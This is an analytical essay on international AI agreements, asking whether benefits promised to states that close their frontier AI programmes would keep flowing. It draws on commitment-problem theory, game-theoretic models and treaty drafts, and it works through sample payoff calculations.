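# Whether promised AI benefits would keep flowing to states that give up frontier AI programmes

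## The bargain and why its promise weakens over time

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A small number of companies build them, most of them in the United States and China. Since 2023, researchers who fear that such systems could escape human control, or give their owners overwhelming power, have drafted international agreements to restrict their development. Some drafts would stop it everywhere. Others would allow only a single international laboratory to develop advanced AI, and ask each state to close its frontier programme, meaning its public or private efforts to build the most capable systems. A state that agrees (a renouncing state) gives up income, military potential and influence in later negotiations. In return, the laboratory and the states that control it (together, the providers) promise a share of what the laboratory produces, which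 might mean access to its models, new medicines or money.

A state that gives up its frontier AI programme fulfils its part of the bargain early, while the other side provides the promised benefits over decades, mostly after it has grown much stronger. A government deciding whether to sign therefore has to guess what the other side will want to do by then.

### Four dates

The bargain has four stages: the renouncing state signs the agreement, it closes its programme, the laboratory makes its first large gains, and the promised benefits fall due over later years. The state's leverage, meaning its ability to make the other side worse off if the benefits stop, changes from one stage to the next.

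| Date | What the renouncing state can do | What the paying side can do |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Refuse, keep racing, publish or sell its research | Offer better terms, threaten sanctions, restrict chip exports |
| Closure | Stop halfway, hide chips, reopen within months | Hold back early payments, demand more inspections |
| First large gains | Restart from an old frontier, leave the agreement | Delay access, keep the best models for itself |
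| Payment years | Protest, vote, use whatever unrelated leverage it has | Cut payments at little risk, block any restart |

A government can halt a training run in a day, but the programme's chips and people disperse slowly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give states 120 days to gather their larger chip clusters into declared sites. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. For a while after closure, the state keeps some restart capacity, meaning the chips, staff, sites and knowledge it could use to resume. That capacity decays even if nobody attacks it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years, and researchers who no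 longer do frontier work lose touch with it.

Some states have leverage that does not depend on an AI programme, though most of the states giving up their programmes do not. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could give up all its AI ambitions and still have leverage over the laboratory for as long as the laboratory needs new hardware.

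### Why a sincere promise can fail

A promise can be sincere and sensible when it is made but no longer in the promiser's interest when it falls due. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem, known as time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Patents are one of their examples. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will invent. Once a new medicine exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, and a government that considered only the future would cancel the monopoly. Inventors who expect that do not invent. A closed frontier programme resembles the finished medicine because the paying side already has what the reward was meant to bring about.

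Political scientists reached a related idea by asking why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave one answer, the commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would prefer fails because one of them cannot bind its future conduct. In his example, the Soviet Union demanded islands and border territory from Finland in 1939, and the Finns refused partly because they feared that conceding would leave Moscow better placed to demand more. The territory was a source of strength in the next negotiation, as a frontier AI programme is.

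Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that large, fast changes in relative strength endanger bargains. A state that expects to weaken wants compensation now for what it will lose later. If that loss exceeds everything the two sides could share in the meantime, no compensation is enough and the bargain breaks down. Slow changes are easier because the parties can adjust terms as they go. An AI agreement could cause an abrupt power shift, because closing one side's programme would weaken it just as the laboratory's gains strengthened the other. The stronger side would then lose little by breaking its promises.

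Suppose a programme is worth *K* to the state that owns it, and a deal to give it up offers benefits worth *U* up front and *L* later, with a probability *q* that the later ones arrive. The owning state gains by signing if *U* + *qL* is greater than *K*. If *K* is 50, *U* is 10 and *L* is 100, it needs to believe that *q* is above 0.4. If the state providing the benefits acts only from self-interest, it will hand over each instalment only while the harm it would suffer by stopping, *H*, is greater than the burden of providing the instalment, *C*. Closure of the programme and the laboratory's gains both reduce *H*. If the owning state expects *H* to fall below *C* before the later benefits arrive, it will set *q* near zero and refuse, even though the deal, honoured in full, would have given it 110 instead of 50. Stafford and Trager's model of technology-sharing bargains gives some help in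 estimating how long *H* will stay high enough.

The analogy with war has a limit that affects the size of *K*. A state that stays outside the agreement keeps a programme, but it also lives with whatever risk an unrestrained race creates. A government convinced that the race will probably kill its own population would sign without any promise of benefits. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on this reasoning. They expect other countries to join once they understand the danger, and treat benefits and sanctions as supplements. The promise of benefits therefore matters most for governments that doubt the danger or think it comes from somebody else's laboratory.

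Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give a reason to doubt that a large enough payment would settle the matter for those governments. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), they asked why some rulers blocked industrialisation when it would have produced enough wealth to compensate everyone it hurt. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted railways and factories for much of the nineteenth century, while British landowners, whose incomes also stood to suffer, mostly did not. They argue that people who lose income but keep political power can tax the gains and compensate themselves. People who lose power have to rely on a promise from winners who no longer need them, so they block the change while they still can.

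Applied to AI, the argument implies that a renouncing state should care less about the size of its promised share than about whether it will still have influence when that share is due. The comparison is imperfect because Acemoglu and Robinson wrote about groups inside one country, where courts and police can sometimes make a government keep its promises, and enforcement between states is much weaker. But a state that closes a frontier programme keeps its territory, army and trade, so it loses less than a displaced aristocracy did. In later work, Acemoglu and Robinson also found that an outside threat makes rulers less inclined to block change. A state that expects to lose the AI race may also be more willing to renounce its programme, since it has less to give up.

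### What the drafts actually owe

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the proposal closest to the bargain described here and one of the earliest. It would give one secure facility a monopoly on advanced AI, while member states ban training runs above a set amount of computing power everywhere else. Members would receive the benefits "equitably", but the proposal leaves the mechanism for others to create. It specifies no amount, no schedule and no remedy for a member that receives nothing.

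It is also unclear who would owe the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first outputs to be scientific discoveries, in medicine for example, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country, so withholding them would save little. The larger sums come later, when general-purpose systems automate much of the economy and profits arise wherever member states deploy them. Hausenloy and colleagues write that such gains will "necessitate equitable economic distribution", but do not say whether the laboratory or the deploying states would have to pay. Two other features of the proposal would make it easier for a reluctant payer to hide that it was withholding benefits. The laboratory must verify that each output is safe before releasing it, so it could describe any delay as caution. Hausenloy and colleagues also accept that security may require broad participation in the ban but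 narrow participation in the most advanced research, which would leave many members unable to check what there was to share. They set political feasibility aside, so it would be unfair to read the proposal as a finished contract.

Miotti did write treaty language in the same year, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). Article VII is a single sentence in which each party undertakes to collaborate in good faith on establishing measures so that "potential benefits" from safe AI reach the whole world. Every party, including the renouncing state, owes this duty, but to nobody in particular, and a party could fulfil it by attending meetings. The article sets no amount or date. Rich countries' 2009 climate finance pledge had both, and they still met it two years late. If a state believes that another has breached Article VII,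 Article XII offers negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose, and Article XIII lets the state leave on six months' notice. Under Article VI, a future agency may lift the ban once it has compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI safely, so the large gains could begin before anyone has agreed how to divide them.

MIRI's 2025 agreement is far more detailed about almost everything else. Scher and colleagues would halt frontier development in every country, including the United States and China, so at the outset there would be no active frontier programme whose benefits could be shared. None of the fifteen articles obliges anyone to deliver a benefit. Members are permitted to keep AI chips under inspection and go on running existing models. Under Article VI they may also buy more chips with a presumption of approval, while outsiders face a presumption of denial. Scher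 and colleagues rightly call this a positive incentive to join. But Article VI also lets the governing council cap the world's yearly chip production, and a member needs the council's consensus to buy chip-making equipment, which depends partly on how likely that member seems to withdraw. Under Article XIII, no party gains access to models that others trained unless the owner agrees.

The council initially consists of the United States and China. It decides by consensus, so either member could apparently block a finding against itself, and it can amend the agreement without any other party's consent. A state with a grievance can demand clarification within five days and then ask the council to rule. The remedies are extra monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions and, at the extreme, sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities. These are suited to catching a secret AI project, but none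 of them makes a defaulting payer pay. A state that leaves does not regain its old position either, because Article XV requires it to remove or disable its chip clusters during the twelve-month notice period.

The bargain does appear in an appendix, where Scher and colleagues sketch six stages by which diplomacy might reach their agreement. One step is "pooled resource mechanisms" that let nations benefit from AI without the cost of fully independent programmes. They offer the sequence as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation, and no article of the agreement includes these mechanisms. Such an article may be needed, because they suggest that the halt could end with a globally monitored development project, and the agreement gives nobody a claim to the gains that a successful project would produce.

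*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows that a bigger vote does not by itself fill the gap. Under the draft, every party has one vote in a conference that sets policy and budget. A fifteen-member council, with ten elected members, decides most matters by majority, so no single state could veto a complaint against itself. Amendments need the acceptance of all parties. A renouncing state would be much better placed to defend a benefit under these rules. But the nearest thing to a benefit is a provision in Article III that allows, but does not require, member states to contribute to safety research and capacity-building, including beneficial uses of safe AI.

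The most recent plan comes from *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. It recommends a "Plan A" in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, open their AI research to each other and the world, and let dozens of companies, rather than a single laboratory, approach the frontier together under shared limits. Each country could destroy the other's AI chips if it accepted the loss of its own. China's benefits would therefore depend on leverage it keeps after signing the deal.

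Other countries get a different promise. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario who speaks only for himself, describes them as observers without a real vote. They follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future AI wealth. The post says including them "isn't strictly necessary", since no other country can do much with AI, but makes "a nice gesture". It thus acknowledges in advance the situation at date four of the sequence. The post also describes a yearly dividend for citizens of $25,000 a head in 2033, rising to $1.6 million by 2035 after adjustment for falling prices, but gives no figure for the foreign share.

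It is also unclear where an unpaid state would take its complaint. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has elaborate machinery for monitoring and destroying chips but no procedure for settling disagreements. In the scenario's example, a dispute over a risky training method ends with the two presidents threatening each other by telephone, and the general rule is that a majority of nations decides, "weighted by bargaining clout". The example concerns safety, but a dispute over money would presumably go the same way, and a state without a programme has little clout. A reply on behalf of the scenario team says that the team debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and still thinks transparency with mutual vulnerability improves on the present. That may well be right for Washington and Beijing, but it does little for other states.

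Even the better-protected promise to China could fail because of US domestic politics. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions most likely to attract Beijing, access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. If one administration granted them anyway, its successor might want them back. Such a type shift, meaning a change in a government's aims or personnel after it makes a promise, can end the promise even if relative strength has not changed. Plan A's designers worry about durability. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START and New START limits on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before lapsing in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only about two years. The planners therefore want to finish the dangerous part of the transition within a decade or two, but other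 countries' share of AI wealth would come due late in that period.

### Where diplomacy stands

As of late 2026, governments are far from agreeing to any of these texts. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development, and no state has yet closed a frontier programme in return for a share of someone else's. The newest institution is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 states founded in July 2026. China had proposed it a year earlier as a body for cooperation and capacity-building. The proposal did not ask members to close anything, so whatever they come to owe one another will not be compensation for giving up a programme.

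No instrument in force obliges anyone to pay a state for closing a frontier programme. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty, but its duties concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its cooperation provisions require parties to exchange information but not to share revenue. The United Nations' Global Digital Compact, also from 2024, is more relevant because it includes pledges to help developing countries build AI capacity, but it is not legally binding.

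## Estimating how long the paying side has reason to pay

A government considering closing its frontier programme needs some idea of when the benefits would stop. A self-interested paying side stops paying once the harm it would suffer from stopping, *H*, falls below the instalment's cost, *C*. Most of *H* comes from the renouncing state's threat to restart. That part equals the chance, *p*, that the state would catch up with the laboratory, multiplied by the damage, *D*, that catching up would do to the paying side. The rest is the reputation, *R*, that the paying side would lose by breaking its word. So it keeps paying while *pD* + *R* is greater than *C*.

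### A worked example

Suppose the payment costs 10 a year, a successful catch-up would do 200 in damage, and the loss of reputation would do 2. In the first year after closure, the state has a 20% chance of catching up if it restarts. That chance halves every year as its capacity to restart decays.

| Year | Chance of catching up | Expected loss from stopping | Payment due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 42 | 10 |
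| 2 | 10% | 22 | 10 |
| 3 | 5% | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 7 | 10 |

Payment stops being worthwhile in the fourth year, when the paying side would spend 10 to avoid an expected loss of only 7. A promise of 10 a year for ten years is therefore worth 30. A state that values its programme at 50 would have accepted 100, but it will refuse the deal at the start because it expects the payments to stop after three years, even if the paying side sincerely intends to make all ten.

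The yearly comparison, if anything, overestimates how long the paying side has reason to pay. A paying side that knows it will stop in year four has little reason to pay in year three, because paying 10 only replaces an expected loss of 12 with a loss of 7 a year later. In year two, paying 10 reduces the loss from 22 to 12, so the paying side breaks even. Only the first payment is clearly worth making, so a state that faces a far-sighted payer should perhaps count on only 10 or 20 in total.

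If the catch-up chance halves every *h* years, payments remain worthwhile for about *h* × log₂(*pD* / (*C* − *R*)) years after the first one, where *p* is the starting chance, *D* the damage, *C* the payment and *R* the value of reputation. Here that is 2.3 years, or three payments. Doubling the damage to 400 adds only one more payment, while a chance that takes two years to halve instead of one gives the state five payments in total. Halving each payment to 5 increases the number of payments to four but cuts their total from 30 to 20. If reputation is worth more than 10, the payments never stop. A negotiator would therefore gain more by slowing the loss of restart capacity than by persuading the other side that a restart would be very damaging.

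Nobody has measured how fast the chance of catching up would fall. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A gap that small makes a quick recovery after closure look plausible, but much of a close follower's speed may come from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a calibration in which 81% of the initial progress of a follower six months behind comes from diffusion, the spread of ideas and techniques from the leader. In that calibration, diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted completely. An international laboratory would not halt and would presumably guard its methods, so it could well be optimistic to assume that an outside state's chance of catching up only halves each year.

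Hardware progress has the opposite effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* also notes that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret project reaches a frozen frontier sooner. This would help a renouncing state only if it could still get new chips and the laboratory had not moved far ahead. In the paper's worked example of two powers pausing together, voluntary cooperation lasts until month 18.9. That figure is for a pause, not a stream of benefits, but it is shorter than the three years in the table.

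Most states have no frontier programme to close. Their chance of catching up starts near zero, *H* is little more than *R*, and on this test a self-interested payer would not pay them even in the first year.

### Why sharing knowledge can outlast paying cash

In the worked example, the catch-up chance falls regardless of what the paying side hands over. Stafford and Trager (2022) asked in *The IAEA Solution* whether the right kind of payment could preserve that chance. Their paper has the most complete model of this bargain, although it is a draft marked as preliminary and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which hosts it, lists no journal version.

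The game has two states, a leader and a laggard, each with a stock of basic AI knowledge counted in whole units. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Research produces a new unit with probability *ν*. With probability *φ*, it causes a failure, such as an accident, that reduces both states' payoffs by *λ*. Each discovery at the frontier has a probability *θ* of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. At the end of the period, the state that is ahead may share as much of its lead as it likes.

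Each unit of knowledge is worth *α* per period while the game continues. The states split this value equally if both hold the unit, and the leader keeps all of it if the laggard lacks the unit. The state that reaches transformative AI first gains *τ* in every later period, and the other loses *κ*. Both states discount the future by a factor *δ*.

Without a deal, the states race until one of them wins or the laggard falls too far behind and drops out. Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one older unit of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. A grim trigger enforces the deal by returning both states to racing permanently if the leader ever fails to share or the laggard ever does research. The laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, the leader is sure to win, and both suffer fewer failures because only one of them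 is experimenting.

Whether the deal holds depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard. In one example, Stafford and Trager set *δ* at 0.95, *ν* at 0.4, *θ* at 0.1, the expected cost of failures (*λφ*) at 0.25, *α* at 0.9, *τ* at 1 and *κ* at 4. Both states cooperate only when the gap is exactly 2. At a gap of 1, the laggard is close enough to prefer its chances in a race. At 3 or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it stops sharing. Other parameter values give a wider range of gaps at which both cooperate, and some give none. If *κ* falls from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every gap. The laggard would now accept it, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to share.

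Cash is different because the leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still. Each period the leader has less to fear from a race, so the most it would pay falls. If a distant laggard would drop out of a race, the gap eventually becomes so wide that the leader can stop paying without consequence. The laggard expects this and does better to restart just before it happens. The leader expects the restart and stops paying a step earlier, so the laggard restarts earlier still. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first, so nobody signs a deal at all. A single large payment at the start doesn't help either, since the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

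Cash deals fail where knowledge-sharing deals survive if discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. When discoveries are rare, the last stretch of payments can be so long that the laggard is content to wait, and for some parameters only a cash deal works. Frontier AI in 2026 looks more like the case where discoveries come quickly. Stafford and Trager also mention that the leader could let the laggard use its technology without revealing how it works. This would leave the laggard as dependent as cash does, which matters because access to the laboratory's models is an obvious benefit to promise.

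The knowledge-sharing deal is hard to apply to a single laboratory. The deal holds because the laggard could resume racing at any time, but an agreement that closes frontier programmes for safety's sake is meant to remove that ability. The laboratory would also be very unlikely to be allowed to teach its methods to dozens of governments. Stafford and Trager's historical case, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology, avoids some of this difficulty because reactors and bombs are at least partly separable.

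In an extension where the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the deal can still survive for some parameters if the leader instead hands over one unit at fixed intervals. It can also collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has discovered nothing new may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

The leader also keeps sharing, however far ahead it gets, if the laggard's failures would do enough harm to everyone. It then pays to prevent reckless research rather than defeat. This adds an accident term to *H* in the payment test, and that term does not shrink as the gap widens. A poor state with old chips and a dangerous project might then remain worth paying for years. But the model leaves out sabotage and war, which a paying side capable of both may find cheaper than a permanent subsidy.

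The model has a more serious limit for the bargain here, because play ends when either state reaches transformative AI. With the parameters above, a lone researcher has a 4% chance of reaching it in each period, so the deal lasts 25 periods on average. The leader does not share its final discovery. It then collects *τ* for ever, while the laggard bears *κ* for ever despite having kept its side of the deal. Stafford and Trager can therefore explain why benefits might flow before the breakthrough, but they cannot show that any would flow afterwards, when the laboratory would have most to give.

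### Agreeing on shares before anyone has won

A deal covering the period after the breakthrough needs a basis other than the laggard's threat to catch up. One possible basis is that neither side knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. One of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take everything, and will end up with 10,000 units while the other falls to 1.

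Suppose the odds are even and each government values resources by their logarithm, so that going from 10 to 100 units is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. In base 10, winning 10,000 units scores 4, and losing, which leaves 1 unit, scores 0. The gamble scores 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much. Because 100 units each would leave both governments as well off as they would be without a deal, 9,800 of the 10,000 units are surplus.

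The surplus shrinks as the likely winner becomes clear. It is 6,016 units when one side has a 90% chance of winning, 3,688 at 95% and 879 at 99%. Both sides would accept an even split only while each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance. At 99%, the favourite would demand at least 91% of everything, and the other side would settle for about 0.01%. Forethought shows that waiting reduces the surplus on average from any starting point, because the surplus lost when new information moves the odds away from even outweighs the surplus gained when it moves them towards even.

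Closing a programme moves a state's chance of winning towards zero. A government that closes first and negotiates its share later will therefore be bargaining at the 0.01% end of the range, though smaller states are already near that end.

The size of these gains depends on Forethought's assumption that value grows with the logarithm of the units a government holds. A government that valued every unit equally would put the gamble at 5,000.5 units and see no reason to accept 5,000 instead. Some leaders may value wealth logarithmically but value each added unit of dominance equally.

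Early agreement creates a surplus but doesn't ensure that the winner will share it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a guaranteed 20% of future power is worth more than a 20% chance of all of it, but that once superintelligence exists the winner has no incentive to share. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies the percentage of the prize that the winner would have to share to cancel the winner-takes-all incentive to deploy first. A competitor that doubts it would receive its percentage will still want to be first.

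On Forethought's own scale, the temptation to stop paying could be modest. A winner that hands over half of 10,000 units drops from a score of 4 to 3.7, while handing over 1% lowers its score by less than 0.005. By comparison, each side gained 1.7 by signing. If the winner cares even slightly about anything else, such as its reputation or the welfare of foreigners, it might keep paying a small share. Those payments would depend on goodwill, though, which can change with the government.

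### Power shifts and type shifts

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival as states, which is a harsher version of the problem. Two of the obstacles it describes apply equally to a promise of benefits.

The payment test represents the power shift as a falling catch-up chance, but the shift also affects penalties. A penalty deters an aggressive government from breaking a promise only if it is at least as large as the gain from doing so. Patell and Guest point out that sums that look enormous today may look trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer. A fine of 200 that is frightening when the agreement is signed could later equal a few days of the laboratory's income.

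The same growth also makes a fixed payment trivial, which a renouncing state might see as an advantage. If the laboratory's income rises a hundredfold while the payment stays at 10, the paying side may keep paying because stopping isn't worth an argument, but the recipient would get only a tiny share of the gains. A payment that grows with the laboratory's revenue avoids that problem, but it remains large enough to be worth withholding.

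The other obstacle is a type shift, such as a new administration disowning its predecessor's promise. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival must either start a preventive war and lose *c*, or trust the stronger state and risk losing a much larger amount, *V*. Trust is sensible only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is at most *c*/*V*.

The same reasoning applies to a state deciding whether to renounce. Suppose it would lose 20 by refusing the deal, because the race goes on, and 100 by signing and then getting nothing. It can accept up to a 20% chance of abandonment. If a hostile government has a 5% chance each year of taking over the paying side, the cumulative risk passes 20% in the fifth year. For benefits due over decades, the deal would make sense only if the paying side were much more stable or refusing were much worse.

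Power shifts and type shifts are more dangerous together. In the earlier example, a government that values its reputation at 12 pays 10 a year indefinitely, even after the renouncing state has lost any hope of catching up. If voters replace it in the first year with a government that values reputation at 2, the payments continue because the renouncing state can still restart its programme. If they do so in the sixth year, when the renouncing state can no longer catch up, the payments stop at once, though the recipient may have spent five years concluding that the promise was safe.

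Large early instalments are poor evidence that a government intends to keep paying. Patell and Guest find that costs a government bears whatever it does later cannot separate honest governments from dishonest ones. A government that plans to cheat has at least as much to gain from being trusted in the meantime. Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a government recovers only if it keeps its word, such as assets in escrow. The early instalments are still worth having for the state that receives them.

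Patell and Guest also give some reasons for hope. A rival only needs enough confidence in a promise to prefer it to the alternative. The promise may not have to last forever if the balance of power later changes again. A state could reasonably give up its programme in return for ten years of benefits if it expected to have another source of leverage by the end of that period.

### Reputation and trade

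A diplomat might object that the worked example sets the value of reputation far too low, because the paying side will want allies, customers and states willing to sign later agreements. A laboratory that cheats one renouncing state will alarm all the others.

The value of this depends on whether the other states act. Suppose twenty states each provide cooperation worth 1 to the paying side. If all of them would withdraw it when one is cheated, *R* is 20 and the payments in the example never stop. If only the victim reacts, *R* is 1 and the payments stop in the fourth year, as in the table. The paying side can also buy off the states that matter most and cheat the rest, so general diplomatic disapproval would not be enough.

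Patell and Guest doubt that reputation could restrain a state with overwhelming power. Voters may not punish leaders for breaking a promise to foreigners, especially if they profit from it. Other governments can punish the state only if they will have something to withhold later, and a dominant state may no longer need their goodwill. Patell and Guest accept that ruling over a resentful world has drawbacks, but they think these are probably too small to make a promise credible by themselves. Forethought has much the same view of reputation and one-off sanctions.

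Continuing trade is a more reliable reason to pay because it does not depend on anyone caring about honesty. Forethought suggests that powers could centralise functions they now duplicate, so that each relies on the other, and cites the European Union's gradual merging of trade policy and regulation. It also describes a long-running exchange in which both sides grow in proportion and answer small breaches with small penalties. This works if each side can observe the other's strength, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The second condition fails almost by definition when a state has closed its frontier programme and the laboratory is advancing rapidly.

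A state that gives up its frontier AI programme may still supply something the paying side needs. The Netherlands could respond to a missed payment by delaying deliveries of ASML's chipmaking machines. Minerals, energy and sites for data centres might give other states similar but weaker leverage. Skilled labour is less reliable leverage, because frontier AI is being developed partly to replace it. A supplier also has to estimate how soon advanced AI could help the paying side find a substitute for what it supplies.

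How long the paying side has reason to pay depends largely on how abrupt the gains are. Patell and Guest stress that a decisive strategic advantage may not be technically possible. If AI adds a few percentage points to growth each year, and the paying side still needs foreign markets and ports, ordinary diplomacy continues and a moderate payment could last a long time. If the laboratory's lead becomes overwhelming within a year or two, reputation and trade are weakest as reasons to pay just when the benefits are largest.

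### Renouncing for safety alone

Scher and colleagues argue that a government that understood the danger would close its programme even without benefits. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same case with little qualification. It concedes that a leader who saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of extinction might gamble, but argues that the real odds are far worse.

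The argument is about a ban that covers everyone, but under the bargain examined here, one laboratory continues its work. A government that fully accepted the argument would want that laboratory closed too, while one that trusts the laboratory to be careful has to decide how much danger its own programme adds.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculated how harmful a catastrophe would have to be for two states to have reason to pause together. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both, while a state that pauses takes full precautions. If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, evenly matched states have reason to pause together once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. For a laggard with a 12% chance of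 winning, the threshold is about 3.6 times that value, because careful development would leave it almost certain to lose.

Their model has no option to renounce, but adding one is simple. By cutting corners against a careful leader, that laggard would raise its chance of winning to about 38%. If a safe win is worth 1, a win from cutting corners is worth 0.85 minus 0.15 times the harm of a catastrophe. Suppose the laggard would get nothing from losing and the laboratory is perfectly safe. It should then renounce without any benefits only if the harm of a catastrophe is at least 5.7. Below that, it must expect to receive a share of the benefits, worth about 15% of a safe win if the harm is 3 and 32% if it has no fear of catastrophe. The more a government fears catastrophe, the smaller the share it needs to be promised.

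Roussel and colleagues note that their model is simplified, since each state chooses only once, both agree on the cost of catastrophe, and domestic politics plays no part. Other researchers have nonetheless found the same general pattern. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can change speed at any time. They found that only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding existential risk to a race could create conditions for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate if it could rely on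 the other to do so.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement becomes more stable the more it reduces the probability of catastrophe, because abandoning it would bring back a larger risk. This helps explain why a state might sign, but gives little reason to expect that anyone will pay it afterwards. The same stability also protects a paying side that stops paying. A government that believes a new race could kill its population cannot convincingly threaten to start one over a missed instalment, and the paying side knows this.

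The threat to restart might become credible again if the laboratory learned to build advanced AI safely and its methods became known, because restarting would then be less frightening. But by then the renouncing state would probably be years behind. The states most likely to be paid are those that the paying side thinks might restart, so they must still be able to and not be too afraid of the consequences.

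## Choosing benefits that are hard to cut off

Benefits are safer for a renouncing state if it would still have them after delivery stopped. In the earlier example, a state with a programme worth 50 was offered 10 up front and 100 later, so it needed a better than 40% chance of later delivery. If 25 of that 100 arrived early in a form the state could keep, it would need only a better than 20% chance of receiving the rest.

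*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides the possible benefits into three categories: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the financial proceeds. The division is useful for negotiators, but each category includes both lasting benefits and ones that can stop suddenly. For example, chips in a national data centre and rented computing time are both resources for developing AI, but the state would keep only the chips after a dispute.

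| Benefit | What the state holds when delivery stops | What erodes it | Help in building dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Savings and whatever it has bought | Spending, inflation | Little, unless someone sells it frontier chips |
| Remote access to models | Past results | Nothing left to erode | Little, if the laboratory screens requests |
| Model copies held at home | A working model | Ageing, chip failure | Considerable |
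| Technical knowledge | Everything it has learned | Staff leaving, a moving frontier | Greatest |
| Medicines and other goods | Remaining stock, and the recipe if it has one | Expiry dates | Usually little |

### What each benefit leaves behind

Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients can spend cash on anything, so they may value it more than goods of the same price. A state that spends three years of payments on hospitals and power stations keeps them even if the payments stop. But future payments are easy to stop, and governments have a poor record with voluntary transfers abroad. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income. Cash is also less useful if the laboratory is the only seller of advanced AI, because the state can then buy AI services only while the laboratory is willing to sell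 them.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, prefer technology to money for meeting basic needs. They argue that aid often comes with conditions and distortions, whereas telephones brought poor countries better information and new income without either. But they are asking what helps people most rather than which benefits are hard to cut off, and a telephone network can also depend on a foreign supplier.

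Remote access leaves a state with the least if it is withdrawn, because the model runs on the laboratory's computers and the laboratory can end the service by cancelling an account. Companies have cut off services at short notice. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their use of its models from 9 July. It had never officially offered the service there, so it broke no promise, but the developers had about two weeks to find a substitute. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara, which said it had paid for its licences in full, sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A renouncing state may not have a court that the laboratory feels obliged to obey.

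A state that holds its own copy of the model can keep using it after a dispute. Suppose that remote access and a local copy are each worth 10 a year, and the laboratory stops supplying both after the third year. Remote access is then worth nothing. If the copy loses 30% of its usefulness each year and the state's chips last four more years, the copy is worth 7, 4.9, 3.4 and 2.4 in those years, or about 18 in total. A steady supply of replacement chips would raise the total to about 23, so the state should want spare hardware along with the model.

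The recipient should also find out who can switch the hardware off. Dennis and colleagues discuss chips with built-in controls that outsiders could adjust as their understanding of the risks changes. If a home copy runs only on chips that need a new licence from the laboratory every month, the laboratory can cut it off by refusing to renew the licence, much as it could cut off remote access, and the recipient pays for the electricity.

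Nobody can take back technical knowledge once it has been shared. Stafford and Trager's model of technology sharing relies on this, because a laggard that keeps learning can still threaten to resume the race. But Dennis and colleagues observe that algorithms and data are of little use without the computing power and staff to train a model. A laboratory could therefore teach its methods generously while the states behind it restrict chip exports, leaving the recipient with knowledge it could not apply.

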